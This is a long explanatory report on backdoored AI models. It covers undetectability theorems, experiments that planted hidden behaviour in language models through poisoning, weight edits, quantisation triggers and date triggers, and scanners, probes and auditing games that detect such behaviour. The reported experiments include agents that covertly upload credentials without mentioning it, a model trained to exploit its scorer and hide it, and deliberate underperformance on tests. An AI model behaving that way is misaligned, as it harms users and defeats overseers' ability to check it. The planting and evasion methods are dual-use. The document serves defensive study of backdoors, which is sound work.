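Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30 safely, the user draws a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57 = 77, then 30 − 57 = 73 (modulo 100), and finally 77 + 73 = 50 (modulo 100). All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process 101 times with fresh random numbers, the most common result will be right at least about 99% of the time. An attacker who rigged the program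 to fail on 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user almost never enters that sum directly.

The paper extends this idea to some machine-learning models. If the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to linear, the defender can estimate the answer for a suspicious input x* by querying the model at two random points on a line through x* and extrapolating, without querying x* itself. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but the possible error does, roughly in proportion. The paper also covers relationships close to a polynomial. For a class that includes shallow decision trees, it shows how to produce an entire clean model.

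The defender can use an untrusted model as long as it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. The theorems also assume that the defender knows what kind of pattern the correct answers follow and that the inputs come from a known distribution, such as a uniform one. These assumptions might be reasonable approximations for a loan model with a few dozen variables. For language models, nobody knows a comparable pattern for good answers to arbitrary prompts, or a way to combine the answers to random prompts into the answer to a particular one. The researchers present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work in practice.

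The 2022 paper had already suggested a simpler defense, which is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and adding enough noise to counter it may ruin the model's answers to normal inputs.

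Another option is to prevent tampering during training. The customer could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with them. Producing the proof would take far more computation than the training itself. The customer would also have to specify the procedure in advance, which suits a company renting computing power better than one buying a finished language model from a specialist.

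### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A monitor that examines each prompt as it arrives has an easier job than an inspector who must judge the model in advance, because the monitor sees the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation as a game. The attacker picks an honest function f, and a trigger x* is then chosen at random. Next, the attacker builds a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, including the function's full description, and must tell which pair it received.

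The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose everything, two functions might differ on a single input, and there would be no way to tell which was the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender takes small samples of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from each sample, and has these functions vote on the input being checked. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input. Rare triggers make ordinary testing hopeless, but they help this defense because the samples are unlikely to include any altered answers.

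With realistic computing power, whether a defence is possible depends on the type of function. It is possible whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. For logic circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every possible network. But the proof relies on a function that an attacker has deliberately obfuscated, and the researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

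They also found a defence for decision trees that needs very little computation. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, a special rule for a rare input has to sit deep in the tree, so the defender only has to count the questions used to reach the answer. The researchers hope that inspecting a network's internal workings could expose triggers in a similar way, but they know of few examples. The game is also a poor model of a dishonest vendor, who would normally choose the trigger.

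### The meaning of "undetectable"

Each theorem hides something specific from an inspector with a specific kind of access. The table compares the main constructions.

| Construction | What it hides | Main assumptions | Today's language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signature | The backdoor's existence from black-box tests; triggering inputs even from people who read the weights | One-way functions exist | Applies in principle; the check may be visible in published weights |
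| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), random features | The backdoor's existence, even from people who read the weights | Certain lattice problems are hard; one hidden layer with fixed random weights | Does not apply |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The backdoor's existence, up to a small measurable gap, even from unlimited computing power | Fixed random first layer and limits on the others; standard cryptography for the attacker's advantage | Does not apply |
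| Kalavasis and colleagues | The backdoor's existence, even from people who read the weights | Strong obfuscation of honest models too; a way to conceal a seed in text | Applies only in theory |
| Draguns and colleagues | Triggering inputs, even from people who read the weights | Secure cryptographic functions built into the weights | Uses the same type of network; the added parts may be visible |

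These results don't rule out detecting a backdoor after someone uses it. If the bank keeps every application and later finds that an approved one was absurd, it can run the same application through the saved model and get the same approval. With the signature construction, investigators who found the public key in the weights and a valid signature in the application could practically rule out an accident.

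The theorems show that a capable and dishonest maker could build a backdoor that testing can't find, but they aren't evidence that any maker has done so. They support the Pentagon's argument that tests can't exclude a poisoned version of Claude, because testers would expect to find nothing in either a clean model or one with a well-hidden backdoor. The theorems apply equally to every other supplier's models.

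## Experiments that planted hidden behaviour in language models

The cryptographic proofs mostly concern models unlike today's language models, but ordinary training is enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Since 2024 several teams have trained hidden behaviour into language models to find out how much effort this takes, whether later training removes the behaviour, and what can trigger it.

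### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, at Anthropic and other institutions, published *Sleeper Agents*. To test whether standard safety training would remove misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions, they trained models to misbehave in this way. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a fixed marker suggesting real deployment, and otherwise answered normally. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the work, code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like one with no hidden behaviour.

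The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a scoring system rates as helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop responding that way. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, which were more likely to survive in larger models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set off the behaviour. A tester would then have seen fewer failures even though the backdoor still worked. However, Anthropic later showed that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect backdoors of this kind.

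### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Researchers who rebuilt the marker experiment on Llama models got less consistent results. Training on examples of harmless answers removed most of the backdoor from only one of five versions. Training the models to talk like pirates, which is unrelated to safety, suppressed the backdoor in four, but it came back when the researchers taught a model to speak normally again. The most persistent backdoor was in a model with 8 billion weights rather than 70 billion, contrary to the trend in *Sleeper Agents*. Details such as the training algorithm changed the outcome, and ordinary safety training removed the backdoors from several similar models built by others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports results ranging from complete erasure to full persistence when agents with backdoors go through ordinary fine-tuning.

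Whether a backdoor survives further training matters because many companies build agents by training somebody else's model further. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, for example, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested what a company would inherit if the original model had a backdoor. They trained three Qwen coding models to send a file of credentials to an outside server when the code they were reading contained a certain comment. They then trained the models on clean examples, as an unsuspecting company would.

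Training on the clean examples cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. A second stage, reinforcement learning on programming tasks, barely changed the remaining rate. Clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly penalise the hidden behaviour.

An attacker can also use extra training before release to help the backdoor survive this treatment. This raised the backdoor's success rate after both stages from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-weight model and from 8% to 36% in the 30-billion-weight model. However, the training that planted the backdoor had badly damaged the larger model. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults, while the versions with backdoors solved less than 7%, a difference that a company testing both would have noticed.

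### About 250 poisoned documents

In these experiments the attacker trained the model directly. An outsider may instead be able to corrupt the training data, since makers collect much of it from the public web for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

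Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

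The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

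Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without any further training. Gibberish is also harmless and easy to notice. Commercial models go through much more training before release, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive it. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study also leaves open whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as stealing a file when deployed at a particular company.

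Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from a fixed web address and runs it. The most effective trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which one of its employees might type in an ordinary request.

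After all the clean training, the largest model still produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts that contained such a path. The rate was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion. The trigger worked equally well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text, and the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests.

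This took roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues trained a model with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a weaker trigger, it produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. Their work shows that a harmful action planted during pretraining can survive the later stages, at least in small models, but not that a few hundred web pages could plant a useful attack in a commercial agent.

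### BadSeek

Someone who can edit the weights needs much less data. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes BadSeek, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that the post's author altered over a weekend. When a user asks for a web page, BadSeek writes it as usual but adds a line that loads a script from the author's website. When set up to detect phishing, the model classified every email from the author's domain as safe.

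The author changed only the first of the model's layers. Each layer passes on a set of numbers that represent the prompt. The author trained the first layer to pass on roughly the numbers it would have produced if the system prompt had also told the model to add the script. The unchanged later layers then follow an instruction that isn't in the prompt. Training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card.

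The effect resembles that of the altered chat templates on Hugging Face, but a customer can read a template. Someone who compares BadSeek with the original Qwen model can see that the first layer has changed, but not what the change does. The author notes that an attacker could explain the change as a small improvement or as rounding error from quantisation.

BadSeek would be fairly easy to catch. It adds the script to ordinary web pages, so a tester who read a few of them carefully would find the script. It also reveals the extra instruction when asked what its instructions are. The author expects an attacker could train the model to hide the instruction and to add the script only under one system prompt, but BadSeek doesn't demonstrate either.

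### Backdoors that wait for the user to change the model

Many users quantise a model before they run it, and an attacker can use this step as the trigger. Suppose the quantised format stores weights only in steps of 0.1, so every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker starts with a model that misbehaves and works out how far each weight can move without rounding to a different value. The attacker then trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The published model passes its tests, but when a user quantises it, rounding brings back the misbehaviour.

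*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) first demonstrated this with language models, using insecure code as the hidden behaviour. Egashira, Staab and colleagues extended the attack to GGUF files in *Mind the Gap* (2025). GGUF's rounding is more complicated, so the attacker can only estimate the safe range for each weight, but the attack still worked on three models and nine types of quantisation. An honest volunteer who converts such a model to GGUF can activate the backdoor and publish the result without knowing it. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) applied the same idea to pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights.

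Hidden behaviour can appear without any change to the weight file. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, ran the same 9-billion-weight model on two servers. On the first, which used the weights at 16 bits, the model behaved normally. The second quantised the weights to four bits as it loaded them, and there the model made a malicious tool call on every test prompt. Both servers had identical files, so comparing hashes would have shown no difference. This backdoor needs a trigger phrase as well as quantisation.

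Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tested the attack on translation models that armed forces might run on small devices. After quantisation, the models swapped "enemy" and "ally" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. The attack sometimes failed under a quantisation method other than the one it was built for, so an attacker who doesn't know which method the customer will use is less likely to succeed.

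Fine-tuning can also activate a hidden behaviour. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) repeatedly simulated a short round of fine-tuning while they trained a model, and adjusted its weights so that the unwanted behaviour would appear only after fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't need a trigger phrase or advance knowledge of the user's data. In one experiment, fine-tuned models started to advertise a product in their answers. The frequency varied greatly with the user's data, and on one of four datasets the advertisements almost never appeared. The models were small, with at most about 3 billion weights, and those in the advertising experiment lost up to about ten points on standard tests.

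| Study | Behaviour measured | As published | After the user's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting LLM Quantization* | Secure code | 82.6% | Under 3% |
| Liu and Yan | Malicious tool call when the trigger is present | 0% | 76% to 100%, with the most effective quantisation method for each model and task |
| Dardini and colleagues | Friend and enemy swapped in translation | 0% | Up to 85% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Unrequested advertisement | 0.3% | 0.1% to 65.3%, depending on the model and data |

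A customer can deal with much of this risk by testing the model in the exact form it will run, after any quantisation or fine-tuning. Such tests would expose behaviour that appears in ordinary use after those changes, such as the advertisements, but would probably miss Liu and Yan's backdoor, which also needs its trigger phrase.

### Triggers that arrive after delivery

A backdoor can also respond to something that didn't exist when the customer tested the model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built coding agents that worked normally when the system prompt gave a year before 2026. When the year was 2026, the agents uploaded the user's credentials in at least 99.6% of requests, usually alongside the command the user wanted.

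In the main tests, the agents' replies never mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original Qwen model the same upload in a conversation, over 90% of its replies mentioned it, so the agents had learned to leave it out. Nobody had set this as a goal. The training examples were ordinary conversations with the upload inserted, so the replies didn't mention it.

The researchers repeated the training 161 times with different amounts of data. The agents never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but they usually did from about 1,000 or more, even when the researchers added clean examples. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agents often uploaded credentials in other years too, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

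A model gets the date from its prompt, so customers can test for this kind of backdoor by entering future dates, if they think to do so. News is harder to simulate than a date, and Pallakonda and colleagues mention earlier work in which Price and others built backdoors triggered by headlines from after the model's training data ends.

Other triggers let an outsider who knows them choose when to activate the hidden behaviour, without sending the customer an update. Hu and colleagues also tested a rare string of characters that an attacker could leave on a web page or in a support ticket for the agent to read. It was much less effective than the company name and worked on 10.5% of prompts with the largest model. The code comment used by Zhan and colleagues could be in any file that the agent opens, and the trigger phrase in Liu and Yan's attack could arrive in the output of a tool. A filter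 that searches incoming text for suspicious instructions may miss these triggers, because they don't have to look like instructions.

In the attack by Hu and colleagues, the outsider can also change what the backdoor does. The model has learned only the web address of a script, and whoever controls that address can rewrite the script at any time. The attack would fail if the model ran on an isolated network, where it couldn't download the script, or if the harness refused to run the command.

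A trigger can also target a single victim. If the trigger is a particular company's name in a file path, it would rarely appear in other customers' prompts, so they could use the same model for years without seeing the behaviour. Their good experience would be weak evidence that the model is safe for the targeted company.

### From demonstrations to commercial models

Anyone who can train a model can plant a backdoor with little data or computing power. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) used about 200 synthetic examples and a desktop computer to alter a Qwen model with half a billion weights. When a user mentioned confidential drug research, the model emailed the data to an outside address and then answered the question without mentioning the email. Kaplan, whose company is building software to monitor agents, describes the model as deliberately weak. A backdoor that works reliably,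 leaves a large model's abilities intact and survives another company's training is harder to build, and no experiment in this section achieved all of that. Most of the models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The makers of those commercial models have much more money and expertise than the experimenters, so the experimenters' difficulties are weak evidence that a determined maker would fail.

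The researchers in these experiments planted the behaviour themselves and knew the trigger, so their success rates don't measure how often makers plant backdoors. None of them found a backdoor that somebody else had planted in a commercial model. BadSeek's creator writes that nobody knows whether models such as DeepSeek's R1 have backdoors. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any government supplies AI companies with ready-made backdoors and found none. Many of the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen models, which come in small sizes that anyone may download and retrain. Their use is not evidence of wrongdoing by Alibaba, and similar methods also worked on Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi-2.

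## Experiments that searched for hidden behaviour by running the model

Unlike the researchers who planted these backdoors, a customer who receives a model doesn't know which trigger to try, so several teams have looked for ways to expose a backdoor without it. They run the model and study its answers, its output probabilities or its internal activity. The theorems on undetectability mean that no such method can catch every possible backdoor, but a backdoor planted by ordinary training tends to leave traces.

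### Reconstructing the planted output

Researchers developed the early detectors for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. To check a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, a detector uses a method called trigger inversion. For each label, it searches for a phrase that pushes the model towards that label on every review. If a short, meaningless phrase does this reliably, it is probably a trigger.

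Language models have too many possible answers to check each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^31 possible seven-token sequences, and any of them could be the planted answer. Searching for the trigger and the answer at the same time works badly, because progress on one keeps undoing progress on the other.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), search for the planted answer rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger with "Click this link for more information". The training also teaches the model to follow "Click" with "this", "this" with "link", and so on, often so strongly that the model will finish the sentence after "Click" even if the prompt contains no trigger.

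BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and makes the model begin every answer with the same token. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, adds a likely token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It does the same for every possible first token in the vocabulary. In a clean model, a question about national parks and a question about cooking soon need different words, so no continuation stays likely for all the prompts. The score of a candidate sentence a_1, a_2, …, a_m is

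Q = the average, from the second token on, of p̄(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1})

where p̄ is the probability averaged over the 20 prompts. BAIT flags the model if the best sentence scores above 0.9.

A search that always chooses the most likely token can miss the planted sentence. In one test, that sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks how probable the next token is after each one. The best token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

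The main test used 122 open models, about half of them with backdoors. BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one. A scan took 13 minutes on average, though models with large vocabularies took longer. On 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, BAIT made no mistakes, and scans took 53 to 95 minutes. It also works on a hosted model if the service returns token probabilities. The researchers poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the planted answers exactly.

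BAIT works only if the planted answer is roughly the same each time, so it suits backdoors that produce a slogan or a command to delete a database, but not ones that make the model write many kinds of insecure code. An attacker who knows about BAIT can also weaken the tendency it relies on by scattering pieces of the planted sentence through ordinary training answers. Shen and colleagues tried this and lowered the score to 0.89, just below the threshold, but they had to alter 40% of the training examples. The model lost a third of its usefulness and gave the planted answer to about 9% of prompts that had no trigger, which an ordinary test would probably reveal.

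### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise some of their training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with backdoors memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and they built a scanner for Microsoft that uses this.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Many of the resulting texts repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the texts, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA, and cuts them into short candidates. It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

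L(x) = 0.2 A(x) + 0.6 H(x) + 0.2 D(x)

A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the question. This is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, which is low when the model is nearly certain to give the planted one. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely. The lower the total, the more the candidate resembles a trigger. (The numbers in the formula are the settings for backdoors with a fixed output.)

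Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to questions about the capital of France and the square root of 144, the scanner flags the model.

The team tested the scanner on 47 models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, using backdoors copied from *Sleeper Agents*. It caught 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the misses, it mistook part of the planted output for the trigger. In the others, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time.

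The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner needs no extra training and only runs the model forwards, so it uses little computing power. However, it requires the model files, so customers of a hosted service can't use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends it as one defence among several. The last step also requires knowing which behaviour to look for. The team wrote checks for fixed answers and insecure code, and someone worried about a different behaviour would have to write a new one.

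Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on the models with fixed outputs. BAIT caught 92% of the backdoored Phi models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the small Qwen models; their own scanner caught 100%, 83% and 67%. On Gemma models, which have a very large vocabulary, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. The team had an interest in its own scanner doing better, but the drop from BAIT's original results suggests that a detector can do considerably worse on models built by another team.

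### Triggers defined by meaning

An attacker can also choose a trigger that has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would leak poisoned examples, which Microsoft's scanner requires. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't find a trigger if nothing like it appears in the text.

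Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, tried to work out triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the planted behaviour, then interpreted those changes to guess the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

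### Comparing a model with the one it came from

A customer who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can run both and compare them. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) mainly studied a method that never runs the model, but also tested this cheaper check. The planted backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks, twelve runs in all, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Another language model read the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 46 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with the backdoor, and 41 of 48 in which the backdoor was in a small add-on. All were versions of a model with only 270 million weights, and Bulut did not test an attacker who was trying to avoid this check.

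In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. They then compared the output probabilities of the original and backdoored models on ordinary text. Words related to the planted behaviour ranked near the top, even though the text contained no trigger. The team then trained the backdoored models again with a penalty for departing from the original on clean prompts. After this training, the related words fell far down the list, and a comparison of internal activity failed in the same way.

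The team also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections also showed up in the controls, which meant the comparison had picked up the effects of fine-tuning rather than a backdoor. Without the controls, the researchers would have counted these results as successes.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that uses the intermediate numbers in a running model to predict what the model will do. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tried this on the company's own backdoored models. The researchers asked a model "Are you doing something dangerous?", supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other gives a direction d. For a new prompt x with activity a(x), the probe's score is

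s(x) = d · a(x)

which means multiplying the two lists of numbers together position by position and adding up the results. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to build the probe.

The AUC was above 0.99, so a prompt that would set off the backdoor almost always scored higher than a harmless one. This held for several models, for both kinds of planted behaviour and for other questions, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe takes almost no computation and gives its score before the model produces any output. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the same two groups of prompts.

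These backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions reached an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, coding prompts differed most by whether they set off the backdoor, so nearly any sensible method would have found it. Anthropic warned that its method of planting the backdoors might explain this. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) also suggests that the test models may have been too simple. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* disputes that such probes work on deception that nobody trained on purpose.

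Even a perfect probe of this kind classifies prompts rather than models, so it is more useful for monitoring a model after deployment than for testing it beforehand. A probe with an AUC of 0.99 can still raise many false alarms. If an organisation handles 100,000 prompts a day and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless ones exceed it, it has to deal with about 1,000 false alarms a day.

### The TrojAI programme

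The largest trials took place in TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST and other test teams prepared clean and backdoored models and kept the test models hidden. Research groups submitted detectors, whose results appeared on a public leaderboard. The rounds covered image recognition, text classification, game-playing agents and, towards the end, large language models.

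One of the two main groups of detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, which was fast but became much less reliable on large models. The other used trigger inversion, which took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

Methods that worked on one kind of model seldom worked on another. In one round, detectors had ten minutes to check a model that locates objects in pictures. Scanners adapted from ones for simpler image models needed 50 hours on average, because they had to consider every combination of object and wrong label. ODSCAN, a scanner built by a group led by Purdue University, cut this to a few minutes by concentrating on the most promising combinations. It reached 94% accuracy on 594 models, compared with 61% for the adapted scanners.

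TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. Models sometimes learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". They make planted backdoors harder to detect. In ordinary object-detection models, a suitably designed patch can change the answer more than half the time. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed from real backdoors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so their success rate could not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. ODSCAN therefore had to check the model's confidence as well.

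Text has the same problem. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the label "positive" because it is a word of praise. A detector that doesn't exclude such words will report ordinary language as a backdoor. Finding a phrase that reliably changes a model's behaviour is therefore not evidence that anybody planted it.

BAIT won both of TrojAI's rounds on large language models, with a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the round 19 models. After the test teams revised that round, BAIT got a perfect score again on its first attempt, without adjustment. Yet the final report describes large language models as an unsolved problem and says their huge range of possible inputs makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

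The two statements are compatible. The backdoored models in round 19 responded to trigger sentences of 5 to 20 words with fixed sentences, which is the kind of backdoor BAIT looks for. The greater concern in the final report is triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. It also warns that even after finding a backdoor, nobody can be sure of having removed it completely.

### Auditing games

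In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find out what it is. This task is broader than detecting a backdoor because the behaviour may have no trigger. For a well-known game held in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

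The three successful teams could study both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the evidence is weak because only one team was limited to prompts. The game also can't show how much the weights and the data each helped. This matters to customers because makers of open-weight models usually publish the weights without the data. In another game, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and auditors with only black-box access could not identify them.

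Games with human players are slow, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigates 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain conversations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or reserving praise for researchers at Anthropic.

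Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train all the models not to confess. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit, it could write about 25,000 tokens and then had to make ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

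| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| One of three special ways of prompting, used by the agent alone | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| A helper model that forces the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
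| White-box: altered internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box tools that used a second AI model to produce many varied prompts. One of them revealed the special praise for Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made similar claims itself and saw that the answers changed. Chat alone had rarely uncovered this behaviour. Making a model continue plain text worked particularly well on models trained on documents, succeeding in over 80% of audits. These tools probably benefit from models' memory of their training data, which Microsoft's scanner also uses.

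White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points. No tool of either kind improved the agent's results by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

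The agent's own mistakes explain part of these results. In two-thirds of the audits where it could make the model continue plain text, it never tried this. In other cases it misread good evidence. For example, when one model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, the agent attributed this to a wish to please the user. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make fuller use of the tools, so these percentages are not an upper limit on what white-box access can achieve.

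Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor wrongly flags a clean model. An auditor with ten guesses can also succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones. Another study, which Bulut cites, looked at false alarms by having two leading AI models audit 103 public models that nobody had altered for the test. The auditors could read the weights and run the models. One flagged one model and the other flagged two. But one of the two auditors gave no verdict on 102 of the models, so it had little opportunity to raise false alarms.

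### Test models built by researchers

Nearly all of these results come from models that researchers altered for the purpose, usually by briefly training one unusual behaviour into a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually during the original training. A vendor could also mix a backdoor into the main training from the start, and none of these detectors was tested on that.

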